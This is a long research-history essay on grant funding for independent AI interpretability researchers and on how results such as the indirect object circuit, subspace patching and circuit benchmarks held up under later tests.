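| Arthur Conmy | July 2023 | Interpretability research with Nanda | $52,000 | 6 | $8,667 |
| Alex Turner | April 2023 | How trained agents form goals, including their internals | $220,000 | 12 | $18,333 |

The first five awards add up to $178,300 for 28 months, or about $6,400 a month. Including Turner's raises the average to nearly $10,000.

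Grant sizes varied partly because of how the Long-Term Future Fund set them. A fund manager estimated what the applicant would earn for similar industry work in the same place, and took about 70 per cent of that. If the applicant had asked for roughly this amount, the fund paid it. Otherwise, the manager considered an adjustment, and was more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one. A person who lived somewhere cheap or asked for little could therefore receive much less than someone with similar skills.

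Oliver Habryka, who evaluated Turner's application, also thought that self-employed people should get 20 to 40 per cent more, to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and other costs that an employer usually bears. Applied together to a job that pays $200,000, the two rules give

$200,000 × 0.7 × 1.2 = $168,000

$200,000 × 0.7 × 1.4 = $196,000

On paper, such a grant comes close to the industry salary, but the recipient has to pay more out of it.

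### How MATS chose $4,800

Scholars in the winter 2023 to 2024 round of MATS received $4,800 a month, or $30 an hour, from the charity AI Safety Support. That is a quarter less than the average of the first five grants above, but the programme also provided housing and an office and reimbursed travel and computing costs.

The MATS stipend in summer 2023 was $40 an hour. According to Rocket and colleagues, MATS later asked alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average answer was $2,160 a month, and 35 per cent would have taken part without a stipend. Some had savings or a job to return to, and others had expected low pay when changing careers. MATS and AI Safety Support settled on $4,800, which would have been enough for 85 per cent of the alumni and was still more than comparable academic programmes paid. The cut let MATS take about 18 more scholars.

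Rocket and colleagues acknowledged that a survey of alumni cannot include people who stayed away because of the pay. They had heard of one person who did not apply for this reason. One of the alumni who would have come for a lower stipend still valued it as a sign that the programme was serious and expected serious applicants.

### FTX and the shortages that followed

When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its founders' philanthropic arm, the FTX Future Fund, closed too. The fund had become a major source of money for AI safety that year. Habryka wrote that a "pretty enormous number of good projects" could no longer afford their previous stipends, and wondered whether the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) should pay much less and accept the loss of some talented people.

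The LTFF raised its standard for funding at the end of 2022. It estimated that 28 per cent of the grants it had made earlier that year would not have met the new standard. Applications rose from 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. In July 2023 the fund had $993,000 in reserve and had recently been spending about $1 million a month. It put on hold the weakest 40 per cent of the grants that met its standard.

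Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, the fund's next report, date the worst of the shortage to about September 2023. The totals in the two reports show how much the fund contracted:

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid per month | 20 | 13 |
| Money paid per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Average grant | $37,200 | $38,000 |
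| Applications accepted | 37.4% | 19.3% |

The average grant hardly changed in size, so the fund mainly cut back by making fewer grants. An appeal for donations helped somewhat. It had raised about $1.1 million by 13 September 2023, and Open Philanthropy's promise to add $2 for every $1 from small donors brought the total to $3.3 million. By spring 2024 the fund's standard for approving grants had fallen back to roughly its early 2023 level.

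The Long-Term Future Fund decided to be stricter with mechanistic interpretability applications because other funders and employers had taken an interest in the subject. Zhang and colleagues called the change mild to moderate, and said that results from the fund's own grantees had helped to attract that interest.

By the end of that winter's MATS programme, scholars reported fewer obstacles overall to a career in alignment, and a lack of mentors or collaborators troubled them much less. But funding had become a bigger obstacle. The survey doesn't record why, but the scholars were about to lose their stipends, and many would have to apply to funds that had just been through a shortage.

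### Five careers

**Neel Nanda** left Anthropic, worked independently in 2022, and was about to join DeepMind by February 2023. He told 80,000 Hours that he had expected to be an ordinary researcher there. The team's leader stepped down a few months later, and Nanda took over without knowing whether he would be good at the job. He has since become a funder. Manifund made him a regrantor in 2025, and his donations there include $13,000 to keep TransformerLens going between larger grants.

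**Arthur Conmy** worked on the indirect object study at Redwood in 2022 and then on ACDC as an independent researcher. When he applied for his $52,000 grant, he was investigating why the indirect object circuit contains negative name movers, the question behind the copy suppression project. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's page on the award, *Arthur Conmy*, cites his earlier papers and Nanda's success with other junior researchers as reasons for it. By January 2025 he was at Google DeepMind. In June 2026 he still described himself as working there, by then training Gemini to behave better. He has since moved to Anthropic, according to his MATS mentor profile, *Arthur Conmy*.

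**Joseph Bloom** studied computational biology before taking ARENA. His LTFF grant in February 2023 paid for research on small transformers that learn to act in a simulated grid. That July, regrantors at Manifund contributed $25,000 towards another six months. In a progress report on Manifund, Bloom told his backers that the work had gone more slowly than expected and probably not advanced the field much. With their agreement, he switched to sparse autoencoders. He joined MATS under Nanda and built a library for training the autoencoders. Lightspeed Grants funded another six months. In January 2025 he was at Decode Research, a small organisation, and by 2026 he led work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute.

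Hoagy Cunningham's first grant was $20,000 for research on hidden messages. Within a year, Cunningham was first author of the paper that applied sparse autoencoders to small Pythia models. A second grant, of $35,300, paid for six months in London to scale up the method. Zhang and colleagues believed Anthropic had since hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to work on sparse autoencoders, but did not name them.

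**Daniel Tan**, who had shown that steering vectors were unreliable, left mechanistic interpretability but stayed in AI safety. Tan (2024), in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, describes six months of trying to make progress, including Nanda's MATS training and a search for refusal circuits in one of Google's small Gemma models that found little of interest. Tan mainly blamed a lack of enthusiasm for the methods, along with a shortage of mentors and collaborators, among other things. It also seemed "pretty damning" to Tan that the indirect object circuit was still the most interesting one anyone had found in a language model. Tan planned to rejoin MATS in January 2025 under Owain Evans, whose experiments mostly study models through their answers.

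These five are easy to trace because they published work or wrote about their decisions. Most entries in the LTFF's tables are a single line with no outcome listed, and Zhang and colleagues warned that the grants they chose to describe were probably not typical.

### Where researchers were working in 2025

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the January 2025 survey by Sharkey and colleagues, lists author affiliations that roughly show where researchers were working by then.

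| Affiliation | Authors |
|---|---|
| Anthropic or Google DeepMind | 5 |
| Universities | 9 |
| Apollo Research | 6 |
| Other small organisations | 9 |
| Independent | 0 |

At least four of the 29 had received LTFF money: Bloom, Conmy, Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo and Jessica Rumbelow. Rumbelow received $195,000 to start an interpretability company, Leap Laboratories. The fund manager who recommended the grant was impressed mainly by the work on strange tokens.

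The list is biased in several ways. Apollo compiled the survey, which partly explains why a fifth of the authors came from there. Several of the professors were established long before 2022, so their careers are not evidence about newcomers. There was also no reason to include people who had given up or juniors still living on grants, so the zero in the last row does not mean that independent research had ended.

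Stefan Heimersheim moved from Apollo to the nonprofit FAR.AI and then, in 2026, to Google DeepMind, according to his page on FAR.AI's website. Bilal Chughtai, another Apollo author, and Callum McDougall co-wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by DeepMind's team. McDougall had shared a $125,000 LTFF grant with Bushnaq and one other person in 2022.

### Were short grants a good arrangement?

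Small grants let a funder try many people cheaply. Turner's $220,000 would have paid for eleven grants the size of Cunningham's first. That first grant led to a widely used method, although its stated purpose was different. Linchuan Zhang, who wrote most of the LTFF's 2024 report, counted the work on sparse autoencoders, by independents and by Anthropic, among the most meaningful advances of 2023.

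A senior figure in AI safety who saw a draft of that report strongly disagreed, arguing that Anthropic's study gave other researchers enough evidence to justify building on it and the independent study did not. Zhang found the argument plausible but not overwhelming, and admitted to lacking the expertise to settle it. If the critic was right, the grants produced less new knowledge than the fund believed, because Anthropic was about to publish a stronger version anyway. The grants would still have trained people Anthropic then wanted to hire.

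Grants also gave a chance to people nobody would have hired yet. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated Bloom's application and recommended the grant, thought that people generally get more done in an organisation than alone, and encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs. But jobs were so scarce that Bloom would probably not get one, and in that case Larsen thought it "great to pay him" to work independently.

Some of the drawbacks of grant funding were practical. LTFF grantees got no health insurance, office or administrative support, and had less job security than employees. Logan Smith was funded for two years, but six months at a time. Independent researchers also often lacked experience with academic publishing. The LTFF spent $40,000 to have outside writers help turn two pieces of research by Turner's team, including the steering post, into papers.

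Computing also became more expensive as the field moved on from circuits in small models. Bloom estimated that one sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 Small took 12 hours on a machine that cost $3 an hour, and that he might need 12 of them:

12 × 12 × $3 = $432

He called this a lower bound, and thought his earlier budget of $10,000 a year might be two to five times too small.

Applicants also had fewer independent sources of money than the number of funders suggests. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45 per cent of the LTFF's money in 2022 and employed the fund's chair, Asya Bergal. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund shares the LTFF's grantmaking team and lists Conmy's grant, which was originally the LTFF's. One group's opinion of a research topic, or one donor's change of plan, could therefore affect much of the field at once. The LTFF has tried to distance itself from Open Philanthropy since August 2023.

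Manifund presents regranting as a way to start new organisations instead of concentrating talent in AI companies. The careers above give it some reason for concern, since Nanda, Conmy, Chughtai, Heimersheim and McDougall all ended up at such companies, where they gained security and access to much larger models. That may be a good use of a few months' pay if the aim is to make those models safer, but a worse one if it is to have people outside the companies who can check their claims about their own systems. However, in January 2025, 24 of the survey's 29 authors still worked outside AI companies.

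### Funding for individuals in 2025 and 2026

Much more money is available now, although a good deal of it is meant for teams. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for $40 million of technical safety research. It has also given $737,000 over two years for research, teaching materials and mentorship to a small group led by Atticus Geiger, who developed causal abstraction. According to *Funding*, a directory updated in March 2026, Schmidt Sciences was offering $300,000 to $1 million per project for interpretability methods that detect deception. At $6,400 a month, $300,000 would support one person for almost four years.

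Individuals can still apply for smaller grants. The LTFF and Manifund were accepting applications in 2026. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* is open to individuals and organisations, and awards typically range from $10,000 to more than $300,000.

Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and it hopes to raise between $2 million and $5 million for 2026. Its appeal cites early grants that turned out well, including $143,000 in 2023 for Timaeus, a research group that has since merged with another and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Manifund calculates that its stake would have grown 53 times, to $7.6 million, which is more than it has ever spent on regranting. The example shows that regrantors spotted Timaeus before larger funders did, but the calculation measures the group's success at raising money, and Manifund picked the example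 after seeing how it turned out.

Manifund expects large donations from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, so it now worries more about finding good projects and people to choose them than about running short of money. It wants some of those employees to become regrantors and fund part of their own budgets. Independent researchers may then depend on the personal wealth of people who work at the companies whose models they study.

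## How well community results have held up

A finding can hold up in one respect and fail in another. Other researchers may repeat an experiment and get the same numbers but show that the original explanation was wrong, as Stander and colleagues did with the network that combines permutations. A correct explanation may apply only to the prompts or the model in the original study. Even one that applies more widely may not be useful.

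Researchers have tested Redwood's indirect object circuit more than any other circuit in a language model, which makes it the best case for separating whether a result replicates from what it means. Its basic measurements replicate. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit on 200 newly generated sentences. Its logit difference was 3.12, against 3.48 for the whole of GPT-2 Small. That is 89.5 per cent, close to the 87 per cent Redwood reported, but it has been much harder to settle what this percentage means.

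### A score that depends on the test

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that go into a faithfulness test, including whether to replace a head's whole output or only one connection, what to replace it with, and at which token positions. Seven earlier studies, including Redwood's and the docstring study, each used a different combination. Miller had helped find the "an" neuron at a hackathon, and Chughtai and Saunders were independent researchers, so the community was largely checking its own work.

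Redwood had described its circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues replaced connections instead, the score rose substantially. The score fell when they used activations from single three-name sentences instead of averages, and when they ablated at every token position. The test closest to Redwood's claim, with separate connections at specific positions, gave a median score well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

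Even the order of the arithmetic mattered. Suppose there are only two prompts, with these invented logit differences:

| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |

Averaging the logit differences first, as Redwood did, gives 2.5/2.5 = 100 per cent, while averaging the two percentages gives 137.5 per cent. The second method also gave much higher scores on the real data. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. Such extreme scores can occur when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits, which makes the divisor close to zero. This supports a reviewer's earlier complaint that Redwood's score compared only averages.

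Miller and colleagues also explained why ACDC had recovered the circuits of two tiny artificial models only when it replaced activations with zeros. One of these models outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only positional information, which is the same for every input, so swapping in an activation from another input changes nothing, while a zero destroys the information. The answer key listed the connections that matter when activations are set to zero, but ACDC's unsuccessful searches had used swaps. When the key matched the search method, ACDC and two rival methods all recovered the circuits perfectly.

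The 87 per cent depends on both the circuit and the test, so it isn't directly comparable with another paper's score. This doesn't mean that Redwood chose the wrong heads.

### Sentences that should break the rule

Redwood proposed that the model discards the repeated name and outputs the other one. That rule gives no answer when both names appear twice, for example when the prompt about Mary and John also mentions that Mary was happy. Redwood had found that such additions cause more errors, but GPT-2 Small still prefers "Mary" in most cases. Nainani and colleagues tested whether the circuit could account for that preference, using sentences with one, two and three mentions of the correct name.

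| Mentions of the right name | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

When both names are repeated, the circuit does far better than the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test. In Redwood's diagram, the heads that detect repetition receive real information only at the second "John", because the original sentences repeat no other name. The test replaces everything else with averages, so the circuit gets no signal that "Mary" is repeated too. It therefore suppresses "John" every time and gets the right answer, which does not happen in the full model because one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the two names.

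The new circuits they then found for the longer sentences used every head in the original circuit and shared 92 and 85 per cent of its connections, with some extra ones from the added words. The list of heads therefore extends to new inputs better than the rule does. But the longer sentences closely resemble the originals, and all the results come from one model.

### Strict tests and the model's mistakes

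Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a circuit into three statistical tests:

1. The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other about half the time.
2. Once researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what is left should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
3. Every connection in the circuit should matter more than a connection added at random.

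Two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed the second and third, and the docstring circuit passed only the third. The indirect object circuit and the circuit for comparing years failed all three.

The first test is very demanding, because a circuit that always scored below the model would fail it, however small the difference. Shi and colleagues also found that the circuits were far better than random selections of components, and that two of them could lose a fifth of their connections with little effect. The failures count against the circuits being complete and free of surplus parts, but the researchers who discovered the circuits had mostly not claimed that they were.

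A more damaging result came in September 2026, when Zhang, Geng and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested Redwood's circuit separately on the sentences GPT-2 Small got wrong. The model rarely makes mistakes on Redwood's task, so a circuit can match it almost perfectly without reproducing any of them. By their measure, Redwood's circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956. It agreed with the model on 99.5 per cent of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2 per cent of those it got wrong. In the other cases, the circuit gave the correct name instead of reproducing the model's mistake.

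Zhang and colleagues found that the gap on this task remained when they compared mistakes with correct answers that were equally close calls. They were checking whether the gap arose simply because models make mistakes when they are almost undecided, when any small disturbance could flip the answer.

To find what was missing, they then added 63 combinations of head and token position to Redwood's circuit and tested the result on 26,000 new sentences, of which the model got 225 wrong. The original circuit reproduced 32 of those errors and the extended one 169, or 75 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Adding random heads or biasing the circuit towards the wrong name did less well. So the mistakes were systematic and came from heads that Redwood had left out because these contribute little to getting the answer right.

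The docstring circuit has a similar weakness. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the heads outside the circuit with averages, the circuit reproduced 77 per cent of the model's correct choices but only 36 per cent of its errors. The result on errors matters more for safety work than the overall score, since people usually want a model explained because they are worried about what it gets wrong.

### Models that differ only in their random start

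Tigges and colleagues found similar kinds of heads doing Redwood's task in Pythia models of different sizes. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (November 2026), He, Wu and colleagues examined GPT-2 Small and five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seed. All six were between 98.9 and 99.8 per cent accurate.

The researchers tested all 16,384 subsets of each model's 14 most influential heads. They replaced each subset's outputs with outputs from another sentence and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. Changing the answer required three heads in GPT-2 Small and two in each of the other models. When the required success rate was 95 per cent, the number was either two or three in models that differed only in their seed. In one of these models, it went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy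 stayed about the same.

These sets are much smaller than Redwood's 26 heads because they include only enough heads to carry the answer, without the earlier steps. Even so, the result limits what anyone can conclude from a single model. The general strategy may recur, but the number of heads is specific to one set of weights at one point in training.

### The dispute over subspace patching

A head or layer usually carries several kinds of information at once, so researchers also try to patch a single direction within its activations. Geiger's group developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses training to find a direction that changes the model's answer in a chosen way when patched. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued that patching such a direction can have this effect even if the model never uses it. Makelov and Lange did the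 research at SERI MATS.

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number. From an input x it computes three hidden values, and from those the output:

hidden values = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The third value carries the number. The first also equals x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in activations from an input of 5. Patching the third value gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the direction that combines the first two values equally gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again

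2 × 2 + 1 = 5

The patch uses variation in the useless first value to switch on the dormant second one. A researcher who looked only at the output would be wrong about where the network stores its number.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The S-inhibition heads that Redwood identified send the name mover heads a signal about which position not to attend to, and this signal passes through the residual stream after layer 8. The layer 8 MLP is on this path, but Redwood had found that it contributed little. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in the residual stream and one in the MLP, then measured how much patching each one reduced the logit difference. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

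| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

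One direction in the MLP seems to carry nearly half the signal, but patching the entire layer slightly strengthens the right answer, and removing a part of the direction that should be irrelevant destroys most of the effect. The paper also finds a direction in the residual stream that passes both checks. That single direction accounts for most of how the heads encode position, which Redwood had not worked out.

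Other researchers had noticed that ROME, the fact-editing method whose side effects a hackathon team had exposed, can change a fact by editing layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. The same reasoning helped explain this. Makelov and colleagues showed that these edits are approximately equivalent to patching one direction, and can work through a dormant pathway in the same way.

Two months later, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objecting to the word "illusion" and to the test behind it. In the copying network, they applied the test to the third hidden value, which everyone agrees is the right one. Removing the part of that direction that cannot affect the output leaves a shorter vector, and patching along it gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the correct answer.

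The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, so it does better. Restoring both shortened vectors to full length gives 5 for both. Either way, the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded in a footnote that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden values swaps the roles. They argued that such a rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix separate components of the model.

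The second objection was that flipping 4.2 per cent of answers means the search found nothing. Wu and colleagues pointed out that the logit measure can show a large effect when behaviour hardly changes. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three with this much effect could together change the prediction. Wu and colleagues also criticised the experiments on facts, in which each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and never tested on others.

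When the Stanford researchers ran their own search, they flipped 70 per cent of answers with the residual stream and 4 per cent with the MLP, almost the same results as Makelov and colleagues. The two sides agreed on the measurements and that this MLP carries hardly any information about position, but they disagreed about whether a patch that works through an unused pathway is an error or a discovery about the network's geometry. In either case, the practical advice for a newcomer is to patch the whole component as well and to test the direction on examples not used to find it.

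### Benchmarks and unstable circuits

Each study had used its own test, so nobody could say which method of finding circuits was best. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark with four tasks: Redwood's, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. The benchmark uses fixed replacement prompts and keeps some test data private. To avoid favouring one circuit size, it scores each method on circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them. One of its two scores is the average distance between the circuit's performance and the model's, where 0 is best.

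On Redwood's task in GPT-2 Small, where lower scores are better, random circuits scored 0.75. Patching every connection separately scored 0.02, and a much faster estimate of the same effects scored 0.03. In Qwen 2.5, a small model from Alibaba, the slow method scored 0.49 and the fast one 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suspected that the slow method did worse there partly because it took so long that they gave it fewer examples. Overall, the fast method did best. GPT-2 Small, the community's favourite model, could barely do any of the other tasks, so researchers can learn little about those tasks from most of what they know about the model.

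The second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular piece of information. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the model's activations. In Google's Gemma 2, for example, experiments to locate the answer to a science question succeeded 82 per cent of the time with ordinary dimensions and 70 per cent with autoencoder features, averaged over layers. The supervised method from Geiger's group did best, as expected, because its training uses the variable it is meant to locate.

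A good average score can still hide a circuit that changes whenever someone repeats the search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 random resamples of each dataset, ran the fast methods on every one and compared the resulting circuits. Their measure of overlap divides the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have ten connections each and share seven, the overlap is

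7 / (10 + 10 − 7) = 0.54

The average overlap across three tasks and three models was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size typically shared a little over 70 per cent of their connections. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 0.80. Changing the search settings could alter them far more. For the year-comparison task in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one combination of settings produced a circuit with an overlap of only 0.09 with the most typical one.

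Part of the variation comes from real differences between sentences. When Méloux and colleagues measured each connection's effect exactly in GPT-2 Small, it still differed a great deal from one sentence to the next, and the fast estimates added noise. They tentatively suggested calling a circuit stable only if the overlap between resamples averages above 0.8. Their results concern one family of automatic methods, not circuits that people work out by hand over months. The overlap also counts trivial and vital connections equally, so the most important connections may be stable even when the overlap is low.

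Later work tries to find that core. *CIRCUS* (2026) runs the search under many settings and reports how often each connection recurs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses the related problem that equivalent sets of examples can produce substantially different circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most successful strategies in a competition based on MIB included combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects.

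### Where the main findings stand

| Finding | First form | Later test | Present standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Networks add by rotating around a circle | Networks with other designs | Circles hold, the way of adding varies |
| Permutations | Networks multiply matrices | A second analysis of the same task | Rival accounts, partly reconciled |
| Docstring circuit | Eight heads find the next argument | Strict tests, model's errors | Main route plausible, incomplete |
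| Indirect object circuit | 26 heads apply a simple rule | New prompts, tests and models | Main heads hold, the rule is too simple |
| Causal scrubbing | A common standard for explanations | Redwood's own use | Useful for rejecting claims, scores hard to read |
| ACDC | Automatic search for circuits | Matched answer keys | Sound on toy models, sensitive to settings |
| Year comparison | Heads and MLPs favour later years | Strict tests | Main parts known, computation unexplained |
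| "An" neuron | One neuron predicts "an" | Its finders' run on varied text | Effect clear, cause unknown |
| Copy suppression | One head discourages repetition | Llama 2 models | Role holds, its trigger partly unexplained |
| Othello board | Network stores "mine" and "yours" | 1,000 altered boards | Holds |
| Strange tokens | Some tokens hardly occur in training | Search of many open models | Holds widely |
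| Steering vectors | Adding a vector changes the text | Many prompts and behaviours | Works unreliably |
| Sparse autoencoders | They separate mixed features | MIB | No advantage in finding known variables |

### Old work under new names

Some critics objected more to how the community worked than to particular results. In early 2023 Stephen Casper, who had set the puzzles with secret rules, accused safety-minded researchers of isolating themselves from the academic field and repeating or renaming its work. He also thought they relied on simple tasks and on explanations that only seemed convincing. He wanted tests of practical value, such as whether a tool helps an engineer find a flaw planted in a model.

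The charge that researchers renamed existing methods has some support. Makelov and colleagues list three other names for activation patching: interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal tracing. Redwood's researchers also did not cite the Stanford group's closely related method, though they knew of it.

In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe give a history of the split between interpretability researchers in natural language processing and the community that grew up around AI safety. They distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic". In its narrow technical sense, it describes work that makes causal claims about a model's internals, and in a broader sense it covers any study of those internals. It can also refer to the AI safety community's work in particular, or to interpretability research as a whole. Researchers in natural language processing had studied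 the insides of language models before that community formed, and many later adopted its label. On this account, a newcomer who searched only for "mechanistic interpretability" could easily miss relevant earlier papers.

The two groups have since moved closer together. Wiegreffe and Geiger helped lead MIB, a benchmark whose other authors include academics from several countries and one independent researcher. Its funders included Open Philanthropy and AI Safety Support, which also funded much of the community's work. MIB only partly meets Casper's demand for common tests, because it measures how well a method locates a mechanism and not whether anyone can then do something useful with it.

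### Usefulness and the turn to pragmatic aims

In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published the broadest criticism of the field's usefulness, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He reviewed the ways interpretability was supposed to reduce AI risk and found almost all of them unconvincing. He doubted that researchers could use it to detect deception in time, and thought too many students were choosing it over more urgent work. In a later review of the post, he wrote that he had become more optimistic about the field, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods such as steering, but still stood by his view of its priorities. The results from MIB and later tests of steering weaken both reasons for his optimism.

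The indirect object circuit has been useful to other interpretability researchers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), for instance, uses it and the copy-suppression head to test a new measure, because others had already established what each head does. It is much harder to name a problem outside interpretability that the circuit has helped solve.

Nanda came to a similar judgement about much of the field. He had resisted Redwood's 99 per cent argument in 2023, but by 2025 he no longer expected researchers to reverse-engineer large models almost completely. That December, his team at DeepMind described a new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They would start from a problem that matters for safety, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try simple methods first. They would use a technique for looking inside the model only if it did better than those methods.

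Leo Gao of OpenAI objected within days, arguing that full understanding was still a worthwhile goal and that the field was making real progress towards it. Gao and colleagues had just trained small models in which most weights were zero, and found much simpler circuits in them than in ordinary ones. Researchers who judge every method by a current task will notice sooner when it is useless, but they may also abandon work that needs years to produce results. Gao's models are evidence that circuits can be simple if researchers train for it, but they don't show whether anyone can explain the models that companies use.

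Christopher Potts of Stanford, a co-author of the reply to Makelov and colleagues, has defended interpretability more generally. People can test a model's behaviour only on the inputs they think of, so he argues that any assurance about other inputs requires some knowledge of the mechanism. As an example, he and colleagues built two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that respond identically to every input after a fixed delay. Tests that compare only inputs with those responses can't tell the networks apart, however many are run, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is after about 17 trials.

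They also tried to establish narrow claims about real language models, such as that some set of at most three heads is enough to carry an answer. Across seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they confirmed 220 of 223 such claims with a fixed limit on the chance of error. These claims cover much less than Redwood's account of the indirect object circuit, but researchers can estimate in advance how many experiments they will need to check them.
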